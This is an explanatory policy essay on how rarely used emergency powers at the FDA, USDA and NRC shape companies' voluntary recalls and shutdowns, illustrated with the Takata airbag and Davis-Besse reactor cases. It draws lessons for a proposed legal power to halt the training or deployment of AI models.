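# How rarely used emergency powers shape voluntary safety action, and what this means for an AI halt power

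## Emergency orders and the voluntary steps companies take to avoid them

Several federal safety agencies in the United States can order a company to stop selling a product, or to stop a federally licensed activity, before the company has had a hearing. Officials seldom issue such orders. Companies usually recall the product or suspend the activity themselves once an official tells them of a problem. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this cooperation depends on the possibility of an order, but the answer matters to anyone considering a new power of this kind.

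An emergency order is a binding government order that requires a company to stop or withdraw something and takes effect before the company has had a full hearing. A voluntary measure is a recall, suspension or restriction that a company adopts without an order, often after an official request. A consent order is a binding settlement, issued by an agency or a court, in which a company accepts set duties. Lawyers call the court version a consent decree. The shadow effect is the influence a power has on what companies agree to while the power stays unused.

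"Voluntary" is a legal label here and is weak evidence of anyone's state of mind. A company that recalls a product an hour before the government would have ordered it to has still acted voluntarily in this legal sense.

### From request to order: section 423

Food recalls illustrate the usual sequence well because Congress made the request a separate legal step. Until 2011, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food other than meat, poultry and egg products, had to rely on companies to recall dangerous food, except for infant formula. In January of that year, the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act gave the agency power to order recalls by adding section 423 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018), the agency still relies on voluntary recalls and can order one if a company chooses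 not to act voluntarily.

Under section 423 (section 350l in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*), the FDA must make two findings before it can use this narrow power. The first is a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated (contaminated, for most purposes) or that its label omits a major allergen. The second is that eating or handling the food will cause "serious adverse health consequences or death" to people or animals, which FDA guidance also interprets as a reasonable probability. *Listeria* in smoked salmon would normally qualify, as would botulinum toxin in canned chili. The power does not cover food that breaks the law in less dangerous ways.

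A case begins with an inspection, a laboratory result, a cluster of illnesses or a run of complaints. Under the July 2021 edition of the FDA's staff handbook, the *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, officials may then tell a company that its product violates the law and recommend that it stop distribution and recall the product. The handbook distinguishes this recommendation from "requesting" a recall. If the company asks whether the FDA is requesting one, staff should explain that it is not, and that the agency has not invoked its mandatory power. The FDA records a recall that follows such a conversation as the company's own initiative.

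The company's lawyers will know, though, what the agency may consider if the company declines. The same handbook, which is public, lists a public notice, a formal request, a mandatory recall where the law allows one, administrative detention of the goods, seizure, and an injunction.

The FDA's formal recall request is a letter that a senior official, the Associate Commissioner for Regulatory Affairs, must approve. The FDA ordinarily reserves it for urgent cases in which a mandatory power does not exist or does not fit, and generally has enough evidence for a seizure, an injunction or a warning letter before sending it. Staff are also supposed to prepare two press statements in advance, one in case the company recalls the product and one in case it refuses. The second is a unilateral warning, a public safety warning that an agency issues without the company's agreement. An agency needs no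 recall power to issue one, and a company whose brand depends on public trust may fear it more than a mandatory recall.

Before ordering a company to act on dangerous food, the FDA must send a letter under section 423(a) giving the company an opportunity to stop distribution and recall the food itself. This is often a second chance, because the handbook tells staff to start the mandatory process within 24 hours of concluding that the legal test is met and that the company is unwilling to recall voluntarily. The model letter gives the company two working days from receipt and sets out what the FDA may order if the company misses that deadline.

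The agency does most of the work before it sends this letter. It must complete an evaluation of the health hazard, get a signed expert memorandum on the adulteration or the undeclared allergen, finalize any laboratory results it relies on, and have its lawyers clear the text. The experts must agree to be available to testify. Staff find a presiding officer for a possible hearing who had no earlier part in the decision, and they draft the emergency order while colleagues are still reviewing the letter that offers the company a chance to avoid it. A threat is credible when the company believes that the agency would carry it out and that the order would survive in court. This preparation helps with both, but it also means that the offer takes the agency nearly as much effort as the order would.

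If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the agency may issue the order under section 423(b). The company must then immediately stop distributing the food and, where the agency requires it, tell manufacturers, shippers, importers and sellers to stop as well. The agency can limit the halt to certain regions or markets if this would not compromise public health. A deputy commissioner signs the order. Under the handbook, it should go out by noon Eastern time, ideally closer to 9 a.m., and otherwise wait until the next day, because two deadlines run from when it is issued. The company has 24 hours to request an informal hearing, and the U.S. Code requires the agency to offer one no later than two days after the order.

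At this point the company has to stop selling the food, but the FDA has not yet ordered it to take back what it has sold. A recall order comes only after the hearing, or after the company has passed up the hearing or failed to raise a genuine factual dispute. If the food has to be removed, the agency amends the order to require a recall, with a timetable and progress reports. If the grounds for the order turn out to be inadequate, the agency has to withdraw or modify it. Only the FDA Commissioner can order a recall or vacate a recall order, and the statute forbids delegating either power.

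The handbook's deadlines add up to about six days from letter to recall order: two working days for the company's answer, up to two days until the hearing starts, one day for the presiding officer's draft and one day for the Commissioner's decision. It would take longer if the hearing ran over or a weekend delayed one of the steps. The halt on sales would come at about the third day.

The section has no clause on court review, so a company that wanted to keep contesting an order would have to challenge it under general administrative law. If the company openly defied the order, the agency would also have to use remedies outside the section, such as seizure or an injunction.

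Orders under section 423 are therefore rare partly because of the procedure itself. The company must first get a formal chance to end the case by agreeing, and most cases reach that stage only after an informal conversation has failed. The FDA records a recall that follows a section 423(a) letter under a separate heading, and the published reason for the recall mentions the letter. The U.S. Code also calls for an annual report to Congress with the number of companies that received the formal offer, the number that did not comply and the number of orders. The report does not have to include the number of earlier telephone calls.

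### Other agencies, other starting points

Only some laws require the FDA to offer a company the chance to recall a product voluntarily before ordering it to act. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory Recall Authority* (2023) requires this for cosmetics. But if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a tobacco product has an unusual defect that would cause serious harm or death, it "shall issue an order" to cease distribution immediately, and a hearing follows within ten days. Officials can still call the manufacturer before issuing the order, but the law does not require them to.

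The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) that oversees meat, poultry and egg products, is an exception. It has no authority to order a recall, according to a USDA white paper. A committee of FSIS scientists, enforcement staff and other specialists recommends one, and the company can offer information in reply. If the company refuses, FSIS can detain the product and, when warranted, ask the Department of Justice to begin a seizure action.

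The USDA can still put a good deal of pressure on companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The USDA's Authority to Recall Meat and Poultry Products* notes that the department can also keep products out of the food supply through its control of imports and its inspection and approval process. In *The unconstitutional recall*, Shawn K. Stevens describes conference calls with at least 20 USDA representatives on the line urging a recall. Stevens is a food industry lawyer and the piece is a commentary, so it gives only one side's account. Companies recall meat at the request of an agency that could not have ordered the recall, so a recall after an official request is not by itself evidence that a recall power prompted it. The prospect of detention, seizure, losing the inspector's approval or bad publicity may have been enough.

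The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, has the most direct power of the three agencies discussed here. Under its August 2025 *Enforcement Policy*, the NRC can make an order to modify, suspend or revoke a license effective immediately, without a prior hearing, if it determines that public health, safety, the public interest or the common defense and security requires it, or that the violation was willful.

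Such an order is hard to overturn. Under 10 CFR 2.202, the federal regulation on NRC orders (as published by FindLaw), the company normally has 20 days to answer. It can ask a presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must then persuade the officer that there is adequate evidence for the order, which is not a demanding standard. The officer cannot suspend the order while considering the request, and a ruling in the company's favor takes effect only after the Commission has acted on it.

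A company facing a possible emergency order has reason to talk, and the NRC has two ways to record what they agree. A confirmatory action letter, as the NRC defined it in August 2025, records a company's voluntary agreement to take certain steps to remove a significant safety concern. The agency expects the company to keep the agreement and will consider an order if it does not. The NRC (2026) has since revised the policy, effective February 27, 2026, and a later NRC note mentions an updated definition of the letter. The second option is a confirmatory order, a consent order whose terms both sides settle before the agency issues it. By consenting, the company waives the hearing and any right to have the Commission or a court review what it agreed to, and the order is as binding as one made after a contested hearing.

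| Agency and subject | Power to stop things before a hearing | Who may use it | Negotiated instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, food | Order to cease distribution, but only after the company has had the chance to recall voluntarily | A deputy commissioner signs the first order; only the Commissioner can order the recall | Company recall, after informal talks or a section 423(a) letter |
| FDA, tobacco | Order to cease distribution at once, with a hearing within ten days | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, through the FDA | Company recall |
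| FSIS, meat, poultry and egg products | No power to order a recall; can detain products | FSIS detains; the Department of Justice brings any seizure action | Company recall on the agency's recommendation |
| NRC, reactors and radioactive materials | Order to suspend a license or stop an activity, effective immediately | The NRC, with written notice to its commissioners and, in some cases, their advance approval | Confirmatory action letter or confirmatory order |

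This pattern has three broad interpretations. The favorable one is that a strong power works best when officials seldom use it, because companies that believe the threat give way early and both sides avoid a fight. Skeptics argue that companies stop worrying about a power nobody uses, so they learn to delay and the agency slides into regulatory capture, in which an industry gradually bends regulation in its favor. The third is a legal objection that officials can use pressure to get what they want without the findings, hearing and court review that would have limited an order.

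The same disagreement applies to a halt power for artificial intelligence, meaning legal authority to order that the training or deployment of an AI model stop at once. If AI developers behaved like food companies, most of the power's effect would come from calls and letters before any order was issued. Its drafters would have to choose between following food law, which requires the regulator to first offer the company a chance to act voluntarily, and nuclear law, which allows an order without warning. They would also have to decide how much evidence an official needs before contacting a developer.

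## The case that a strong power works best when seldom used

The view that a strong power works best when seldom used comes mostly from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book about ordinary business regulation. It argues that regulators get the most compliance when they start with persuasion and keep severe penalties in reserve. Ayres, a legal scholar, and Braithwaite, a criminologist who had studied how inspectors deal with coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, expected a well-run agency to issue few severe orders, so a low count did not worry them. But they also thought that companies must believe the agency can and will punish them if it has to.

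### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw an agency's options as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the wide base, where an inspector explains the problem and asks the company to fix it. A company that refuses gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution. The next step is a temporary shutdown or license suspension, and the tip is permanent loss of the license. The steps vary by industry. The FDA handbook's options for a company that declines to recall food also form a rough pyramid, from a public notice up to an injunction.

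Escalation means moving up the pyramid as a company resists, and the rule for when to do it comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modeled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A company cheats by evading the law, and the regulator "cheats" by punishing a company that is cooperating. If the two sides expect to keep meeting, a good strategy is tit for tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating when the other side cheats, and forgiving once it stops.

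Braithwaite's fieldwork suggested that companies often care about more than money, contrary to what Scholz assumed. In places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, he watched the managers of profit-making nursing homes agree to expensive changes because the law required them or because the inspector had persuaded them that residents would benefit. Managers like these resent being treated as crooks, and may stop policing themselves if an inspector opens with threats. Other managers will take advantage of an inspector who never threatens anything. Tit for tat suits both kinds, and Ayres and Braithwaite put a lot of weight on the fact that two very different accounts of motive lead to the same advice.

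They also cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the federal price-control office during the Second World War. He concluded from that experience that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the dishonest 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment. These are one official's impressions, but they explain why penalizing very few companies could affect how most companies behave.

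Punishment also takes more resources than persuasion. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines, and companies will respond by looking for loopholes, which the government must then close with ever more detailed rules.

### Agencies with large powers and quiet habits

Ayres and Braithwaite use the term "benign big gun" for a regulator with enormous powers and a gentle manner. The term comes from a study in which Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One cluster of agencies had drastic powers but never or hardly ever used them. Australia's central bank could take over other banks, the broadcasting regulator could close a station by revoking its license, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at extraordinary cost. These agencies also hardly ever prosecuted anyone.

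This is the closest the book comes to direct evidence for the idea, and it is weak. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether these agencies met their goals better than others. An agency too friendly with its industry would also favor persuasion and rarely use its powers.

Their case therefore rests mainly on theory. They predict that cooperation will be most successful when an agency plays tit for tat and has a range of penalties with a very severe one at the top. The more severe the top penalty, the more of the agency's work should shift to the base.

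The threat of using a strong power should stay in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who thinks of a way to cheat, remembers the tax office, and drops the idea without working out the odds of an audit. He still thinks of himself as honest, and mostly behaves that way. But if an auditor later treats his innocent mistake as fraud, he will care only about winning. They think companies are similar, and that a power everyone knows about doesn't need mentioning.

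Because the effect depends on what companies believe, an agency can sometimes influence them with less power than it seems to have. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors, who had only tiny fines available to them, talked about the humiliation of a court appearance and presented prosecution as the inevitable result of refusing to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined company could expose it.

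They suggest that an agency might get years of cooperation from one famous case in which it used its full power against a large company and won. Losing such a case could do a lot of damage, and so could careless public remarks about the agency's powers. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian broadcasting regulator complained publicly that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger," and they wonder whether broadcasters then took its remaining powers less seriously. On this view, an agency should use its full power occasionally, in cases it is likely to win.

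The economist Thomas Schelling had made a similar point about war. A threat to hurt someone works best when the harm stays in reserve, and having to carry it out means the threat has failed. In a 1966 passage that Ayres and Braithwaite quote, Schelling added that an adversary may begin to move because he expects no resistance, and that meeting some early may still change his mind. Ayres and Braithwaite use this to argue for escalating by degrees.

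### What a threat is worth to the company

The economists Segerson and Miceli modeled the same bargain more formally in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). In their model, polluting companies make agreements with regulators because legislation may follow if they don't. An agreement can save both sides money because it gives the company more freedom in how it meets the goal and costs less to administer. Their 1998 article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, has a subtitle that leaves open whether such agreements are good or bad news for environmental protection.

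A simple example with invented numbers shows why the answer could go either way. Suppose that a regulator with a halt power asks an AI developer to pause a model. A voluntary pause would cost the company $40 million. An ordered pause would cost it $200 million, because it would last longer, come with legal bills and frighten customers. Let *q* be the chance that refusing leads to an order that stands, which combines the chance that officials issue the order and the chance that it survives in court. If the company refuses, its expected cost is *q* times $200 million. It agrees to the pause if

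40 ≤ 200*q*, or *q* ≥ 0.2.

If *q* is 0.25, refusing has an expected cost of $50 million, so the company pauses fully and is on average $10 million better off than if it had refused. If *q* is 0.1, the expected cost of refusing is only $20 million. The company won't pause fully to avoid that, but it will spend up to $20 million on a partial fix, such as restricting some features or customers, if this ends the matter.

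The regulator might well accept a partial fix. If it insists on a full pause, it has a one in ten chance of getting an order that stands. A partial fix that reliably removes a fifth of the danger does more good on average, even before counting the cost of a lawsuit. An agency short of lawyers has still more reason to settle.

In both cases, the public record shows no order, and the regulator can report a cooperative company and a voluntary measure. But the company conceded everything the regulator wanted in one case and, measured by cost, half as much or less in the other. The shadow effect exists in both cases, and its size depends on *q*, which outsiders can't see.

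In the model, an occasional order could also lead other developers to prefer a full pause. Suppose that ten developers each put *q* at 0.1 and are offering partial fixes. If the regulator issues one well-prepared order that survives in court, and the other nine raise their estimate to 0.25, each of them will prefer a full pause. This assumes that they believe the case resembles their own, which is a strong assumption in a small industry where every dispute is different.

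A real company would also try to change *q*, for example by lobbying, hiring better lawyers or disputing the evidence. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, builds a related model in which politics determines both how strong the threat is and how likely the government is to carry it out. A company facing a $200 million order should be willing to pay a good deal to make the order less likely, and some of that money will go to lobbyists instead of safety.

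### When a threat is too drastic to believe

The main theoretical objection, which Ayres and Braithwaite raise themselves, is that a penalty may be too severe for anyone to believe it will be used. The only effective sanction many agencies have is to withdraw or suspend a license. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that officials can defend it only in extraordinary cases, and the station's owners know this. A very harsh law can therefore produce little regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to juries that will not convict when they think the sentence is excessive.

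A tougher law can weaken the threat of an ordered pause. In the bargaining example, if the cost of an ordered pause doubled to $400 million, the company would agree to a full pause at any *q* of 0.1 or more. But officials may hesitate to do that much damage, and judges may look harder for a reason to stop them. If *q* falls from 0.25 to 0.08 as a result, the expected cost of refusing drops from $50 million to $32 million, and the company no longer agrees to a full pause.

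The reply is that agencies need intermediate penalties. Suppose the same regulator can also impose a $50 million fine for refusing, and the fine has a 90 percent chance of being upheld. Its expected cost is $45 million, enough to make a full pause cheaper even if nobody takes the threat of the $400 million order seriously.

Ayres and Braithwaite make the point with five offenses of rising seriousness and a law that offers only two penalties, both suited to offenses in the middle of the range. The public would think either penalty too harsh for the two mildest offenses, so these go unpunished. Both penalties are too light for the worst offense, and a bold company may find that committing it is profitable. Adding milder and harsher penalties would fill these gaps.

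Rising penalties can also discourage delay. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a company may gain by refusing at first even when compliance would be worth its cost, because negotiation puts off the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the company loses this advantage if each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections.

This argument seems right, but it suits slow problems better than emergencies. Climbing the pyramid takes time, and contaminated food may harm people before officials reach the third step. When the danger is immediate, they may have to start near the top. Ayres and Braithwaite also admit that persuasion will fail with a company that cares only about profit and expects to deal with the regulator just once. And some managers are too stubborn to respond to any threat. For them, the purpose of the top step is to stop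 the activity, whether or not anyone learns from it.

### Takata

The Takata airbag recall is probably this view's best example of escalation. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators whose propellant could degrade after years in humid air. A degraded inflator could burst when the airbag opened and throw metal fragments at people in the car. By late 2014, recalls of its driver-side airbags covered mainly humid regions.

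The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, then learned of a driver-side failure outside those regions. On November 18, it publicly demanded a national recall in *USDOT Calls for National Recall of Defective Takata Driver Side Air Bags* (2014). Eight days later it sent Takata a letter threatening fines, a public hearing and possible court action, according to Fox Business' *US agency threatens fines, legal action against air bag maker*.

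Takata had until midnight on December 2 to answer NHTSA. A spokesman described the company's answer as "neither a yes nor a no," according to *Takata passes to automakers for decision on airbag recall* (Dalton, 2014). But Takata's letter said that the evidence did not support a national recall and that the government had no authority to make a parts supplier carry one out (Associated Press, 2014). In terms of the model, the company was telling NHTSA that *q* was low because an order would not survive in court.

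The public demand did get results, but from Honda rather than Takata. On December 3, while a Takata executive was defending the refusal before Congress, Honda announced it would extend its own driver-side recall to all 50 states, PBS NewsHour (2014) reported. Honda was one of Takata's biggest customers, and the cars carried Honda's name. By February, other carmakers had also issued recalls themselves while Takata was still resisting, according to WHYY's *US to fine air bag maker Takata $14,000 per day*.

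On February 20, 2015, NHTSA fined Takata for not fully complying with two orders for documents, as Fortune (2015) reported, so the fine was not formally a penalty for refusing the recall. It was $14,000 a day, the highest the law allowed, according to EHS Today's *US to Charge Takata $14,000 per Day over Recall Investigation* (2015). That is about $5 million a year, so the fine would have taken almost eight years to reach the $40 million of the example above. When Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx announced it, he called the fines "not enough" and asked Congress for a new law, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Takata fined $14,000 per day for failing to cooperate* (2015). The middle level of NHTSA's pyramid was weak, and Takata's lawyers surely knew that.

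The fine may still have mattered as a sign that the agency was prepared to go further. On May 18, six months after the public demand, Takata filed four reports stating that a defect may arise in some of its inflators. *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015) put the expanded recalls at nearly 34 million vehicles. The recalls included passenger-side airbags nationwide, well beyond what NHTSA had asked for in November.

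Takata signed a consent order the same day. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2015), the company had to keep cooperating with the investigation, hand over test results, use its best efforts to have employees testify under oath, and write a plan to get more cars repaired. NHTSA could enforce these duties in federal court and kept the power to order wider recalls after consulting the companies. In return, NHTSA stopped adding daily fines, and Takata did not admit liability. Even if the fines had run every day from February 20, they would have totaled only about $1.2 million.

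After the filings and the consent order, millions of new inflators still had to be supplied and fitted. In June NHTSA opened a formal proceeding with a public docket, and on November 3 it issued the Coordinated Remedy Order to the carmakers. By then the recalls covered about 19 million vehicles, according to the order. NHTSA sorted the vehicles into risk groups by age, climate and airbag position. Carmakers had to have enough parts for the highest-risk group by March 31, 2016, and finish repairs on most of the recalled vehicles by the end of 2017, according to a fact sheet (NHTSA, 2015). The schedule was binding because a law passed in 2000 let the agency impose one where slow repairs risked death or serious injury. Even so, the agency developed it through five months of information requests and meetings.

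Takata signed another consent order on the same day in November, this time admitting that it had failed to report defects within five days in connection with six recalls. NHTSA (2015) set a civil penalty of $200 million, its largest ever, with $70 million due in cash and the rest depending mostly on whether Takata broke the agreement. Takata also agreed to phase out the suspect propellant and accept an independent monitor for five years. Threatening a company with a further penalty if it breaks an agreement is the kind of enforcement Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

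The Takata case broadly fits the theory. NHTSA asked, threatened, fined and then settled, and it never had to order Takata to declare the defect. It is less clear which step changed the company's mind. The department wrote that Takata acknowledged the defect "at the Department's insistence," but that is the account of the side that prevailed. Takata had objected that the evidence was too weak, and investigators kept testing inflators throughout the winter and spring. Takata's customers had also already started recalling cars, so it had less to gain by holding out. The threat of a hearing and a lawsuit may have been decisive or one pressure among several.

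### Threats in fast-changing industries

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defends threats for a different reason. In *Agency Threats* (2011), he argues that they suit industries that are changing rapidly, such as those built around a newly invented technology, where regulators don't yet know the important facts. He thinks they are much harder to justify in settled industries.

Wu uses "threat" to mean a warning letter, official speech or private meeting in which an agency tells companies it may act if they do or keep doing something. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, sets out Wu's reasoning at length in order to attack it. Wu argues that without threats, an agency facing a new technology can only make law or leave the area alone. A rule made early will probably last for years despite resting on poor information, and court challenges will leave everyone uncertain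 in the meantime. Doing nothing gives up public oversight while the industry is taking shape. A threat commits the agency to less, and officials can drop it if they turn out to be wrong.

Wu cites a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to let customers use the applications of their choice. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company quickly settled through a consent decree, paying $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Wu also cites letters in which the Federal Trade Commission warned retailers that clothing sold as bamboo might really be rayon. He notes that such a letter can stop a practice before the agency knows all the facts. Brito considers this approach dangerous, mainly because it lets officials avoid the procedures that normally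 limit them. He replies that an agency short of facts should find them.

Ayres and Braithwaite reach a similar conclusion. They think regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, but they want a real penalty behind it. Wu, by contrast, asks when threats make sense even if the agency could not enforce them.

With a new technology, the uncertainty that makes threats attractive to the regulator also makes an order harder to defend in court, which lowers *q*. An AI developer that knows more about its model than the regulator does could reasonably expect to win, and might offer only a partial fix. Lawmakers could raise *q* by letting officials act on less evidence, as the NRC's rules do by requiring only adequate evidence to keep an immediate order in force. This would also make it easier to halt a safe model.

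## The case that an unused power leads to delay and capture

The NRC needs little evidence to order a shutdown, but it has rarely done so. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the agency had ordered an operating power plant to shut down once in 28 years. That was in 1987, after the agency discovered control room staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

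Watchdog groups and some scholars of regulation find the low count worrying, though Ayres and Braithwaite would not find it worrying in itself. A company that has never seen an order, the critics argue, will treat a regulator's deadline as the start of a negotiation. In the bargaining model, *q* falls while the power goes unused, so companies offer less and take longer to offer it. Disuse also affects officials, who have no recent case to show them how much evidence is enough. A company can always point to the last company that got a concession, so each settlement makes the next order harder to issue.

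The best evidence for this view comes from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie about 20 miles east of Toledo, Ohio.

### Davis-Besse

The core of a reactor like this one sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The lid, or vessel head, is six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless lining. Tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and guide the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel, so the lining has to keep the water off the carbon steel.

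In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure could eject the nozzle and cooling water would pour out of the hole. On August 3 the NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 plants of this general type. It classed 12 plants as already cracked or highly susceptible, and asked their operators to shut down for inspection by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that the date had no scientific basis. Staff picked it because it gave operators five months to plan and book scarce inspection crews.

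By the start of November, ten of the 12 plants had inspected or agreed to inspect in time. The NRC let an eleventh, D.C. Cook Unit 2, run until January 19 because it had already been shut down for part of the year. That left Davis-Besse, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown on March 30, 2002.

The case against waiting was strong. Inspectors had found cracking at all six other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer. FirstEnergy sent photographs of its vessel head from earlier shutdowns, but their poor quality made them inconclusive. On November 16 the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut the plant by December 31, with a memo calling operation beyond that date without an inspection "unacceptable." The agency's lawyers had no legal objection. On November 21 the draft went to the commissioners, with notice that staff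 intended to issue it after at least five business days.

The NRC never issued the order. The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on December 31 but not on January 5, and staff couldn't give them a good answer. On about November 27, a senior manager called the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him the status of the draft order, and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary. By that afternoon, the company had given the NRC a list of measures. FirstEnergy would shut down the reactor by February 16, run it slightly cooler until then (598°F instead of 605°F) to slow the cracking, keep backup safety systems available by postponing their maintenance, and dedicate an operator to responding to an accident.

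On November 28, between 12 and 16 NRC staff debated the offer for several hours and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. They then voted on the narrower question of whether a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before February 16, and everyone agreed that it was not. The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he accepted the offer on November 29.

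FirstEnergy shut the plant on February 16. During repairs in early March, it found a cavity beside one nozzle, about five inches long, up to five inches wide and six inches deep. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold the water in. GAO noted that the lining was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge and crack.

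NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The agency's preliminary estimate was that the head might have lasted another two to 13 months. An NRC spokesman told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool if the lining had broken, though this would have been "a significant challenge." David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, disputed that those systems were reliable. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

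### Why the NRC settled

Part of the explanation is that the NRC depended on the company for information. To estimate the risk of waiting, staff multiplied two numbers. The first was the yearly chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of coolant, which they put at 1 in 50, partly from company data. The second, the chance that such an accident would damage the core, was FirstEnergy's own figure of about 1 in 370. This gives

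0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year,

or about 1 in 18,500. That roughly doubled the plant's existing risk of core damage. It was also more than five times the increase, 1 in 100,000 per year, above which NRC guidance would generally rule out a change to a plant's license. For the seven weeks alone, the agency put the added risk at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the level its guidance suggested for relaxing a plant's operating limits. Officials told GAO that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher still, because the calculation ignored corrosion.

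The NRC also had inspectors at the plant, but they relied on the company to interpret what they saw. Boric acid kept fouling the air coolers in the reactor building, and FirstEnergy cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The NRC rated the company a good performer and assumed that it had the problem under control. Even the terms of the November deal were unclear, and the "dedicated" operator turned out to have other regular duties.

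Fear of losing in court also made staff reluctant to act. Under NRC rules, they could act if they lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe, but many told the Inspector General that they would not act without absolute proof of a violation. A senior official said that litigation was so burdensome that the agency tried to make sure it would win, and that Davis-Besse was a gray area. GAO called this a Catch-22 because the NRC could get proof of a leak only by shutting down the plant and inspecting it.

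In this case the fear was probably misplaced. FirstEnergy's nuclear president told the Inspector General that, shortly before the draft order went to the commissioners, he had offered to shut down before December 31 if staff still doubted the plant's safety. He said the NRC would only have to telephone, not issue an order. He gave this account after the cavity was discovered, when the company had a strong reason to look cooperative, but the NRC director confirmed that the company had offered to shut down without an order. About a week after the offer, the NRC called and asked what the company would do instead of shutting down.

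The NRC also had to consider that people relied on the plant's power. FirstEnergy warned of tight winter electricity supplies in northwestern Ohio and the expense of two shutdowns a few months apart. An NRC engineer believed the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, so the plant might have sat idle for six weeks waiting for one. These concerns were reasonable, and they grow with the number of plants affected. Robert Card, the US energy undersecretary, worried that other reactors might also have serious corrosion. In remarks carried by Nuclear Engineering International, he said that closing half the nuclear fleet for six months would nearly double demand for natural gas. "It can't be done," he said. Operators who know this have less reason to fear an order that would affect many plants at once.

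Critics of regulators often point to career ties, arguing that officials go easy on companies that may later hire them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They add that a plausible story like this is far from proof. None of the Inspector General's five findings on Davis-Besse concerns career ties.

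The effect of habit is harder to establish. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Capture theorists often cite the letter, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected.

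At Davis-Besse, habit mostly meant that the NRC lacked practice in deciding whether to shut a plant. It had no guidance for that decision, so staff borrowed the guidance for license amendments. That guidance lists five safety principles without explaining how to weigh them, and staff acknowledged in a briefing that four of the five were not explicitly met. Nobody kept a record of the November 28 meeting, and the agency took a year to write down its reasons. Officials defended the process to GAO as the one they used for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Using it may have been part of the problem, because the NRC handled a possible emergency like a routine request from a license holder.

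The D.C. Cook extension may also have weakened the NRC's position. Once the agency had let one high-risk plant run into January, it was harder to insist that December 31 was a safety limit for another. Even after FirstEnergy found the cavity, the NRC used a negotiated instrument, a confirmatory action letter issued on March 13 (NRC, 2002).

### The NRC's defense

The Inspector General's most serious finding was that the delay came "in large part" from a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected this finding on behalf of a unanimous Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003). He conceded that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what the company was promising. He called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading."

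Meserve argued that staff considered cost only after agreeing there was no significant safety concern. The August letter had always allowed operators to justify a later date. The draft order was a precaution, and the NRC would have issued it if FirstEnergy had failed to make its case. The cracks inspectors eventually found were within the range staff had predicted, and none posed an immediate hazard. Nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion in November, so using it to condemn the decision was "Monday-morning quarterbacking."

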